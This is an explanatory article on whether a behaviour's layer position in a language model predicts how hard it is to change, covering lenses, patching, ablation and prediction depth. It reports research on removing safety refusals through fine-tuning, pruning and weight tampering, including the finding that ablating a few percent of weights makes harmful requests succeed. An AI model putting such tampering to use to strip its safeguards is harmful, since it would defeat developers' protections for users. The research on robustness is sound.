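# Two meanings of "deep" in language models: where a behaviour sits in the layers and how hard it is to change

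## Late in the network and hard to change: two separate properties

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. The open models that researchers study most often have a few dozen layers. "Deep" has two meanings here. A computation can be deep because it happens many layers after the input. A behaviour can also be deep because it is hard to change, as a deep conviction is. Researchers can measure each property separately, and whether the two go together is an empirical question.

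The question matters most for safety training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can weaken that refusal even when the new data are harmless. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal on a benchmark does not show how stable the behaviour will be after such an update. If a behaviour's position in the layers did show this, an engineer could inspect a model before further training and predict how much of that training its refusals would survive.

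### What a layer does

A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step in this form:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that arrives at layer l, and F is the function the layer computes with its own weights. In a standard transformer, F consists of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately.

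Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus the output of every layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Whatever layer 10 adds is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it.

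After the last layer, the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and over 250,000 in BLOOM. A higher score means a higher probability that the token comes next. A refusal begins when an opening such as "I cannot" scores higher than one such as "Sure".

A contribution from layer 3 counts exactly as much in the final sum as an equal contribution from layer 30. But the layer 3 contribution is also an input to every later layer, while the layer 30 contribution is an input to only the few layers after it.

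### Two senses of depth, and what "robust" needs to specify

Layer position means where in the stack something is read, computed or changed. "Early" means near the input and "late" means near the output. Researchers give the position as a layer number or, to compare models of different sizes, as a fraction of the total number of layers. In *Skin-Deep*, for instance, the activations for harmful and ordinary requests lie furthest apart at layer 22 of 32 in one Mistral model (a fraction of 0.69) and at layer 46 of 48 in a Yi model (0.96).

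A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as refusing when a request is harmful. Its robustness is how much pressure of a specified kind it withstands. When "deep" describes a disposition, it means robust and does not imply anything about which layers produce the behaviour.

The kind of pressure has to be part of the claim. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) separates attacks on a model's inputs from attacks on its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and attacks on its weights. Attacks on weights come in two sorts that behave quite differently, so it is useful to count four kinds of pressure:

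- altered prompts, such as role-play or an optimised string of odd characters;
- changes to the activations while the model is running;
- direct edits to the weights, such as setting some of them to zero;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

Each way of changing a behaviour has its own unit of difficulty. For fine-tuning, it might be the number of examples or training steps; for direct edits, the share of weights removed. Resilience to one attack is only partly correlated with resilience to others, according to the same work. There is also no settled way to measure resilience. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test of 21 open-weight models against nine tampering threats, because earlier evaluations had used data, metrics and attack settings too varied to compare.

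Researchers can grade dispositional depth without examining a model's layers or other internals. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ranks a model's values by the mildest intervention expected to shift them: a prompt, prompted reasoning, fine-tuning, or a return to full-scale pre-training. Values of power and tradition in Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 fall in the two most resistant grades. The lowest grade has the best support, since the prescribed method matched in all 12 prompt cases but in only one of five fine-tuning cases.

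"Depth" has also meant a number of output tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call safety training shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) continues this usage.

### Three ways of locating a behaviour

Localization means assigning a behaviour to particular layers, or to smaller parts such as attention heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream. There are three kinds of method: reading, intervening, and moving weights between models.

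Probes and lenses read a model's activations without changing the model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer to predict some property, such as whether the prompt is harmful. A lens converts the vector at a middle layer into token scores, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. If either method succeeds, the information is present at that layer in a form the method can extract, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. Even when a probe is accurate, an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes could separate harmful from benign prompts even in base models,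 which had no safety training. The probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned models built from them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Intervening means changing an internal state and watching the output. In activation patching, researchers copy a state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. In ablation, the experimenter instead removes or neutralises a part and sees what the model can no longer do.

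The components sufficient to restore a behaviour can differ from those necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the invented example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring a single neuron in the upper layer is enough to bring the answer back, yet an attention head in the layer below is also necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activity differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activity on a single prompt. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. The reason is redundancy. If five components each carry enough signal to flip the answer, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one may change nothing.

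Patching one place at a time also misses some interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses an idealised class of cubic interactions between parts joined by simple affine connections. Single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class with two sites, and 71.4% with five. An intervention does establish that a given change, at a given place, alters the behaviour on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues add that this does not show that the place is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result extends to new kinds of jailbreak.

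The third family swaps weights between two versions of a model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used two 64-layer versions of a code-writing model that differed in how often their programs timed out, and built hybrids with some layers from each. Swapping layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, accounted for roughly half the difference. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced all of it or slightly more, while swapping the first and last quarters had almost no effect. Such a swap shows which layers' weights carry the difference between two particular models, but it doesn't measure how much training would erase that difference.

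The methods can also disagree about a single model. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave five models text with typos and similar damage, then used three methods to find the layer responsible for the resulting errors. They looked for the layer where activations changed most, the layer where restoring the clean activation fixed the answer, and the layer where a small trained add-on repaired the damage best. The three measures peaked at different layers. In the two models with reliable restoration results, restoration tended to help least at the layers that changed most, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so each correlation rests on only about three to five independent data points, but strongly negative values are hard to reconcile with the two methods measuring the same thing.

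### Four inferences from place to robustness

Four inferences would connect the two senses of depth, and each makes a prediction that an experiment can check.

One could argue that behaviours formed in late layers are harder to change, because those layers work on the output of all earlier layers and so the behaviours depend on more of the network. If so, they should need more training to remove.

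*Late means a thin coating.* This view draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation, so the two cannot both hold in general. Lee and colleagues build a similar assumption into the *Skin-Deep* fragility score. For each layer, the score measures how far apart harmful and benign prompts lie along a chosen direction, with less credit where that direction matches a known refusal direction. It multiplies each layer's value by l/L, the layer number over the total number of layers, and adds up the results. Separation at the last layer therefore counts twice as much toward fragility as the same separation halfway up. This weighting affects the ranking of models. Among eight models, a ranking with uniform weights correlated at 0.69 with the original, compared with 0.88 for a ranking that used only the later half of the layers. The behavioural evidence for the weighting is also limited. Among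 models that were safe at the start, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score and was the only one that did not comply with every harmful test request after fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. One model cannot show that this match between score and behaviour is due to the depth weight rather than the rest of the formula.

Related ideas about surfaces make it easy to infer that a behaviour in the late layers is a thin coating that is easy to change. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly adjusts style, for which about a thousand examples can be enough, and in the same passage cites work that places instruction-following in the final layers. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) suggests that values emerge in intermediate layers and that later layers are closer to "surface realization".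 "Surface" here refers to wording, which could be easy or hard to change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the picture of a detachable "alignment layer" over a neutral core, because safety training updates the same weights that encode knowledge and skills. The "alignment layer" is a metaphor and doesn't refer to a particular layer of the network.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests whether a developer can preserve refusal by protecting the layers that carry it and letting customers train the rest. This approach might fail because the components that carry a behaviour may change during fine-tuning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the components behind several tasks in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B while fine-tuning all the weights. The components shifted during training, attention far more than MLPs, even on a task that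 the model already performed with over 85% accuracy.

*Concentrated means fragile.* This inference concerns how much of the network a behaviour occupies. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama 2 chat models for their importance to safe responses and to general ability. About 3% of the weights mattered for safety alone. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90% and left general ability largely intact. They propose that this sparsity could serve as a measure of brittleness and may help explain why fine-tuning undoes safety so easily. Their own results cast doubt on that explanation. If fine-tuning worked by damaging these weights, freezing them should have stopped it, but freezing gave resistance only to minor changes.

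### A model with two weights

A small network with two layers and one weight in each shows why none of the four inferences follows from the definitions. Its output is h = w1 + w2, where w1 is in the early layer and w2 is in the late layer, and the model refuses as long as h is above 0. Raising either weight by 1 raises h by 1, so training against refusal lowers both weights equally, say by 0.1 per step.

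| Starting weights | What training can change | Steps until refusal ends | Weights at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: w1 = 3, w2 = 0 | both weights | 15 | w1 = 1.5, w2 = −1.5 |
| Model B: w1 = 0, w2 = 3 | both weights | 15 | w1 = −1.5, w2 = 1.5 |
| Model A, with w1 frozen | w2 only | 30 | w1 = 3, w2 = −3 |
| Wider margin: w1 = 9, w2 = 0 | both weights | 45 | w1 = 4.5, w2 = −4.5 |

Model A refuses because of its early layer and model B because of its late layer. An ablation experiment would correctly identify the layer in each case. In A, setting w1 to 0 ends refusal and setting w2 to 0 changes nothing, while in B the reverse holds. Yet both models stop refusing after 15 steps, because h starts at 3 in each and falls by 0.2 a step. Refusal is therefore neither harder nor easier to remove in B than in A, even though it sits in a later layer.

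Freezing w1 in model A keeps the weight that carries refusal at 3, but refusal still disappears because w2 falls to −3 and cancels it. This takes 30 steps instead of 15. Freezing w2 would also have given 30 steps, so the gain comes from training fewer weights, not from choosing the right one to freeze. Tripling the margin does more than either freeze. With w1 = 9 and nothing frozen, refusal lasts 45 steps. How long refusal lasts therefore depends on the size of the margin, and position has no effect.

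In this example, spreading refusal over the layers helps it survive ablation but makes no difference under training. A third model, with w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 1.5, spreads refusal evenly, and its refusal also lasts 15 steps of training. It does better than model A under ablation because removing either weight leaves h at 1.5, which is enough for the model to refuse.

### What the two-weight model leaves out

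In a real transformer, the late layers take the early layers' output as input, and F is nonlinear, so a late layer can amplify an early change or correct it. Even a fixed amplification changes the arithmetic. Suppose the late layer doubles whatever the early layer writes, so that h = 2w1 + w2. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so w1 now falls by 0.2 a step and w2 by 0.1, and h falls by 0.5. From h = 3, refusal lasts 6 steps, whichever weight it came from. With w1 frozen it lasts 30 steps, and with w2 frozen it lasts only 8. Which layer is frozen now matters a good deal, and predicting the difference requires measuring the amplification, which can't be inferred from the layer numbers.

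Real models differ in whether their later layers damp or amplify a disturbance. Labiosa and colleagues tracked the disturbance caused by damaged input text through the layers of several models. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the later layers absorbed between a fifth and three fifths of it. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it mostly grew toward the output, and within the Qwen2.5 family it grew more in larger models. The effect of a change to early weights also passes through the later layers, so it may be amplified or damped in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

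The gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, also varies in size from layer to layer. The pattern depends on where the designers put the step that rescales the residual stream. *Closing the Loop* (2026) logged gradients in a model that runs the same 24-layer block repeatedly. When the rescaling came before each layer's computation, the usual design today, the gradient shrank about eightfold from the first layer to the last. When it came afterwards, the last layer received nearly all of the gradient, and the other 23 received gradients at least five orders of magnitude smaller. *Controllable AI* (2026) also describes early layers in the usual design as receiving richer gradients than late ones, and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that the later layers of very deep models of this type pass their input through almost unchanged.

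A behaviour stored in late weights might change more slowly, but training could still remove it by changing the early weights, as it removed model B's refusal partly by changing w1. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so a gradient eight times smaller does not necessarily produce a step eight times smaller.

Direct evidence shows that the choice of layer can affect training. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trained small sets of added weights in different regions of Llama-3.1-8B and compared how well each region learned several kinds of task. The early layers learned lexical binding best, even after the experimenters equalised the capacity of the added weights. The comparison measured how well the model learned something new, and a separate test would be needed to measure how durable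 that learning was.

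## Reading a prediction before the last layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

To relate where a behaviour sits to how hard it is to change, researchers need a way to see how a model's answer develops across its layers. Lenses are the easiest way, since they need no labelled examples and produce a prediction in ordinary tokens at every layer. Many claims that a model "decides" something at a certain layer are based on lens readings, so they have the same limits.

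### GPT-2, layer by layer

Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying the unembedding of the 48-layer version of GPT-2 to the vector after every layer instead of only the last. The name comes from logits, the raw scores that the unembedding gives to tokens.

The readings mostly made sense. One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the leading token was for a while "oreceptor", which would have made "autoreceptor", before later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the leading token changed from "million" to a comma, so the model missed the correct "billion". In general, the earliest layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and later layers improved on it. By the middle of the network, the model's final top token usually ranked high, if not first.

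One exception was a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", yet the word ranked low at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept a usable record of the word to be able to copy it, so a low rank in a lens doesn't mean the information is missing.

The post also explains why the method could easily have failed. A lens reading depends on how a model encodes its states as well as on what it computes. A network could produce exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make its lens readings gibberish. GPT-2 probably keeps similar coordinates throughout because each layer adds to the vector it receives, and because weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) favours many small changes over one large one.

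### The output with every later layer set to zero

The logit lens follows from the update rule h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)). Applying the rule repeatedly from layer l to the end gives the model's real scores:

scores = Norm[ h(l) + (the sum of all later layers' outputs) ] × W

Here Norm is the final rescaling step and W is the unembedding. If one sets the sum in the middle to zero, what remains is the logit lens:

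LogitLens(h(l)) = Norm[ h(l) ] × W

The logit lens gives the scores that the model would produce if every later layer added nothing, which amounts to zero-ablating all the remaining layers at once. Using zero is a weakness because later layers may add much the same vector whatever the input is, and the unembedding may depend on that constant part.

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails on several models released after GPT-2, including BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had tried keeping the last layer and zeroing only the layers between it and the one being read. This helped a little, but on a sample passage the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, whereas GPT-2's layers had almost never resembled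 the input.

The lens's readings can be biased even when they look plausible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions in a text and compared them with the average of the model's real output, which an unbiased lens would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. By comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models that differ 75-fold in size are only 0.0068 bits apart. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, the probabilities of some tokens will reliably rise toward the last layer and others will fall, whatever the prompt, so those shifts are not signs that the model is responding to the input.

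The coordinates also drift across layers. The way dimensions vary together differs more between layers that are further apart, and the final layer often differs sharply from the ones before it. A few dimensions with very high variance add to the problem. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on.

### Learning a correction for each layer

The tuned lens repairs both faults with a learned step before the unembedding:

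TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens( A × h(l) + b )

Every layer has its own A and b. The offset b is a fixed vector that replaces the zero, so it can represent what the later layers add on average. The matrix A translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. Training starts with a lens that changes nothing, then adjusts A and b over 250 steps to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The model's weights stay frozen. A full set of lenses takes less than an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

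The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, including its mistakes, rather than the correct next token. A probe trained on correct answers may learn to work out answers that the model itself never reaches, but doing this would not reduce the tuned lens's training loss.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens was less biased and predicted better than the logit lens across the models they tested. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often the top token at each layer of a 12-layer model matched the token that came next, measured on 204,800 tokens of text.

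| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The same data show that a model can lose a correct prediction in later layers. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer for 47% of the text but at the last layer for only 39%, so the model lost a correct top prediction in 8% of the text. Belrose and colleagues saw a more severe loss when they gave models worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

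A lens could match the output well by using features that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens's prediction. They erased each direction by setting it to its average value and measured how far the prediction moved. Then they erased the same directions inside the model, let the remaining layers run, and measured how far the real output moved. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two sets of effects had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. No direction had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model, but even the directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the model.

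This is good evidence that the tuned lens draws on features the model uses. But the test covers directions in general, averaged over ordinary text, so it can't establish that later layers act on the top word in a particular reading.

Belrose and colleagues also took a lens trained on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On conversations it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text it lost at most 0.3 bits per byte. Fine-tuning had turned a text predictor into an assistant but barely changed the coordinates that the lens relies on, so a stable encoding does not show that a model's behaviour is stable.

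### Early guesses and later choices

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens, which works on more models than the logit lens, to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the lens's top token at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in the corpus, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, a different token had replaced about 80% of the common first-layer tokens and nearly all of the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

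They then gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with the options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels a film review "positive" or "negative". In the first half of the network, the permitted answers rose together to the top of the ranking, and the models chose between them in the second half. On the reviews, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, so anyone reading its predictions at an earlier layer would have concluded that it labelled most reviews "positive".

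Activation patching gave evidence that does not depend on a lens. Gupta and colleagues took the activation at the answering position of a film-review prompt and copied it into an exam prompt at the same layer. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, because the remaining layers could still gather the exam's options. Past a certain layer, the copied activation made the model answer the exam question with "positive" or "negative". This switch happened close to the layer where the permitted options first filled the top ranks under the tuned lens.

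That agreement held in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B the lens put the changeover too late, partly because "neutral" ranked near the top on film reviews, even though it was not one of the task's options. The patching experiment also confirms only part of the account, namely when the activation comes to carry the *set* of possible answers. To show that the choice between A and D happens later still, one would have to patch between two exam questions with different correct letters and find a later changeover.

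How early a token becomes readable varies a good deal with the kind of token. These are rough averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token the model is about to write | Layer where it first ranks top |
|---|---|
| A determiner such as "the" | 5 |
| A noun, verb or adjective | 20 |
| The answer to a factual question, if it is one token long | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
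| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

The last three rows illustrate why the layer where a token becomes readable doesn't measure how robustly a fact is stored. A model asked where the Statue of Liberty is may write "New York City". On these averages, "New" would become readable near the end of the network and "City" less than halfway through, although both belong to one fact. "City" becomes readable earlier because "New York" is already in the text and makes it easy to predict.

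The frequent tokens read from early layers may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined a tuned lens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the matrix A did almost nothing, and removing the offset b made the readings nearly the same as the logit lens's. All of the tuned lens's advantage at those layers came from b, which is the same for every input and so would naturally favour common words.

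Gupta and colleagues had looked for a related artefact. They retrained the lens with the influence of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. They also found that the lens's average probability for each token matched the average in the model's output. The retraining is the stronger evidence, because a lens that ignored its input and always predicted by word frequency would also match those averages. Gurnee and colleagues studied a different model, so the disagreement is unresolved. Both sets of results fit a more modest claim, that the early layers contain little information that a linear map can use to predict a specific next word.

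### One question read three ways

Gurnee and colleagues also propose a successor, the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change to the vector at layer l affects the vectors near the end of the network, at that token and all later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer, and the lens applies the usual unembedding to J × h(l). If J left h(l) unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The tuned lens learns which output usually follows a given state, whereas J estimates which words that state tends to promote, now or later in the text.

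The difference appears in a question with a hidden step. The model must first identify the planet Mars and then give its colour, red. Layer numbers here are percentages of the network's depth.

- With the Jacobian lens, the top token is "color" soon after layer 38, then "Mars", then "red".
- With the logit lens, layers below 58 give fragments such as "vah" and "valea". "Mars" and then "red" appear above that.
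- With the tuned lens, the top token is "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" never takes first place.

The Jacobian lens suggests that at layer 38 the model had only registered that the question was about a colour. Someone with only the tuned lens would conclude that the model already had the answer and spent the remaining layers confirming it. The lenses differ because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so once a state indicates that the answer will be a colour, the lens does best by predicting the most likely colour immediately. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, says more generally that regression from one layer to the last also picks up concepts that later layers have yet to compute.

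Gurnee and colleagues supported this with interventions. On questions with a hidden step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. The review reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, though its author expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. On small models, however, *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Such comparisons depend on the measure used. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found the Jacobian lens the worst of the three at matching the model's next token, because it isn't designed to do that.

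The new lens also has limitations. It can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there.

Other successors produce whole phrases. Patchscopes, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, copies a vector into a second prompt and has the model describe its contents. The vector may be unlike anything the model normally processes at that point, which can distort the description. Other researchers train a separate model to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues report that such models often reconstruct the original prompt and reason from that, so they can give a convincing answer without really reading the activation.

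### What a lens reading licenses

A lens reading shows only that, for a given input and token position, a particular linear map can recover a particular word from the vector after a particular layer. A different method can point to a different layer, so a claim about the layer where a model "decides" is incomplete unless it names the method. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) measured the layer at which a model's preference between two answers first appears. Across 30 items, the median was layer 4.5 with a logit-lens comparison of the answers' first tokens, layer 11 with the paper's own measure of commitment, and layer 15 with a measure based on attention alone.

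A word may also be readable without later layers using it. *MicroLens* (2026) combined readings with edits in the small model Gemma-3-4B-it. In questions that required the model to get from Dallas to Texas, "Texas" was readable at the token "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping in another state there redirected the answer 92–98% of the time. But once later tokens had picked up the word, editing it at "Dallas" no longer affected the answer, although a heatmap of readings would show the same word in both places.

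In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked image-reading models questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. Using only the tuned lens's scores for the two leading answers, "yes" and "no", across the layers, probes could still recover much about the picture that the question had not asked for and the answer did not require.

Lenses also miss things that the model uses. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that an attention head may write something that favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Both lenses would give that head a low score, and it takes activation patching to distinguish it from a head that does nothing. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer whose units are unusually easy to interpret. Most of its feed-forward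 units responded to specific features of the text, but only about half wrote anything that decoded to a recognisable category of words. The concepts that did not decode this way were mostly abstract. That is a concern for safety research because "this request is harmful" is closer to an abstract concept than to the name of a state.

A reading also doesn't show which weights produce a tendency. The residual stream is a running sum, so when a word first becomes the top prediction at layer 20, most of its score may come from much earlier layers. Layer 20 only had to add enough to put the word ahead of the next candidate.

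In the two-weight model from the previous section, a logit lens reading is a poor guide to how fast training removes refusal. A lens applied after the early layer leaves out w2 and reads only w1. The reading is 3 for model A, where refusal is already readable, and 0 for model B, where refusal appears only after the late layer. Yet training removes refusal equally fast in both. When model A stops refusing, its w1 is still above 0, so the lens still shows refusal at the early layer.

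To measure how hard a behaviour is to change, an experimenter has to try to change it. Lens readings can still help by providing a measurement to compare with the result. For example, Belrose and colleagues use the tuned lens to measure prediction depth, the layer after which the top token for a given input stops changing. An experiment can test whether answers are harder to change for inputs with a low prediction depth.

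## Do answers settled in earlier layers hold more firmly?

Within one network, answers that settle in earlier layers tend to be harder to disturb, which is the opposite of what the everyday sense of "deep" would suggest. The evidence is stronger for image classifiers than for language models. It also concerns answers to single inputs, which differ from general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

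### Early answers in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth for networks that classify small images. They read the middle layers with nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of a lens. To classify an image at a given layer, the method finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations at that layer and takes the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this class matches the network's final answer at every layer onward. If the same method applied to the raw pixels already gives the final answer, and every layer agrees, the depth is 0.

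They compared this depth with four other properties of an answer:

- its output margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest;
- its input margin, the smallest change to the image that would flip the answer;
- its consistency, the share of separately trained networks that agree with the majority's answer;
- its learning time, the training step after which the answer stops changing.

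Across 25 networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, average prediction depth correlated at −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with the input margin, so images settled in earlier layers tended to have wider margins of both kinds. The second correlation adds less evidence than it seems to, because Baldock and colleagues estimated the input margin by dividing a gap between class scores by its gradient, so both margins depend on the same scores.

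To test consistency, they trained 250 networks, each from a different random start and on a different 90% of the data. Nearly all the networks agreed on images with a low prediction depth, but they often disagreed on images with a high one. Answers that settled in earlier layers were also more often correct, and the networks had usually learned them earlier in training.

A firm answer can still be wrong. For some photographs of birds flying against a blue sky, the networks settled on the same wrong answer, "airplane", in early layers. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) treats early settling as a warning sign of shortcuts in the data. When a dataset contains a shortcut that is easier to learn than the real feature, the network learns it early in training, and the affected images get a low prediction depth. The network would give the same answer after retraining on the same data, but probably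 not after training on a new dataset without the shortcut.

Baldock and colleagues also tried to show that margins affect depth. They trained a network with a loss that stops increasing the correct class's score once it matches the others. The network had an average output margin of 0.0002, compared with about 16 under ordinary training, and separated the training images by class only in its last layers. This result would be expected if small margins cause answers to settle late. But they also changed the optimiser and the learning rate, and they acknowledge that many unknown factors may have contributed.

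The input margin measures resistance to altered inputs, and consistency measures whether training from scratch would produce the same answer again. Neither measures how much further training it would take to change an answer the network already gives.

### A weaker link in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the learning-time comparison in Pythia 12B, a language model with 143 evenly spaced public training snapshots. For each multiple-choice question, they found the snapshot after which the model's answer no longer changed and compared it with the question's prediction depth, measured with the tuned lens in the finished model. The two were positively correlated on all eleven reported tasks, with correlations ranging from 0.16 on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.66 on PiQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks.

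The result depends partly on the lens. With the logit lens, two of the eleven correlations were negative, one of them −0.34. The result also has little to do with the model's accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the model scored 21%, no better than guessing, and the correlation was still 0.50.

If an answer stayed the same from early in pretraining to the end, that is only weak evidence that it is durable, because the later training was not aimed at changing it. Fine-tuning the model to give a different answer is a much harder test.

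The link between early settling and accuracy is also weaker in language models than in image classifiers. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured prediction depth in five language models on 11 datasets, some of them in several versions. Of the 85 correlations they list between settling late and being wrong, 81 are positive, but only 27 are above 0.3 and none reaches 0.5. Right and wrong answers mostly settled at the same few layers.

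In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and measured how much each affected later computation. The layers that mattered were no later for harder competition mathematics problems, or for questions that required chaining more facts together. They did not measure when the top answer settles, so this result does not contradict Belrose and colleagues. But it suggests that answers may settle late because the options are close, rather than because harder questions need extra reasoning in the late layers.

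In models that write out long chains of reasoning, the relation with accuracy reverses. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in each response whose predictions came close to their final form only in about the last 15% of the layers. Responses with a larger share of these late tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 over eight model settings and four benchmarks, and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. Each correlation was calculated from only five groups of responses, which tends to make correlations large, but the direction is clear. A plausible reason is that words like "and" settle early while the numbers after an equals sign settle late, so a response with many late tokens may contain more calculation. The share of late tokens therefore reflects the kind of text the model wrote and can't be used to judge how firm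 its conclusion is.

### Misleading examples and the late layers

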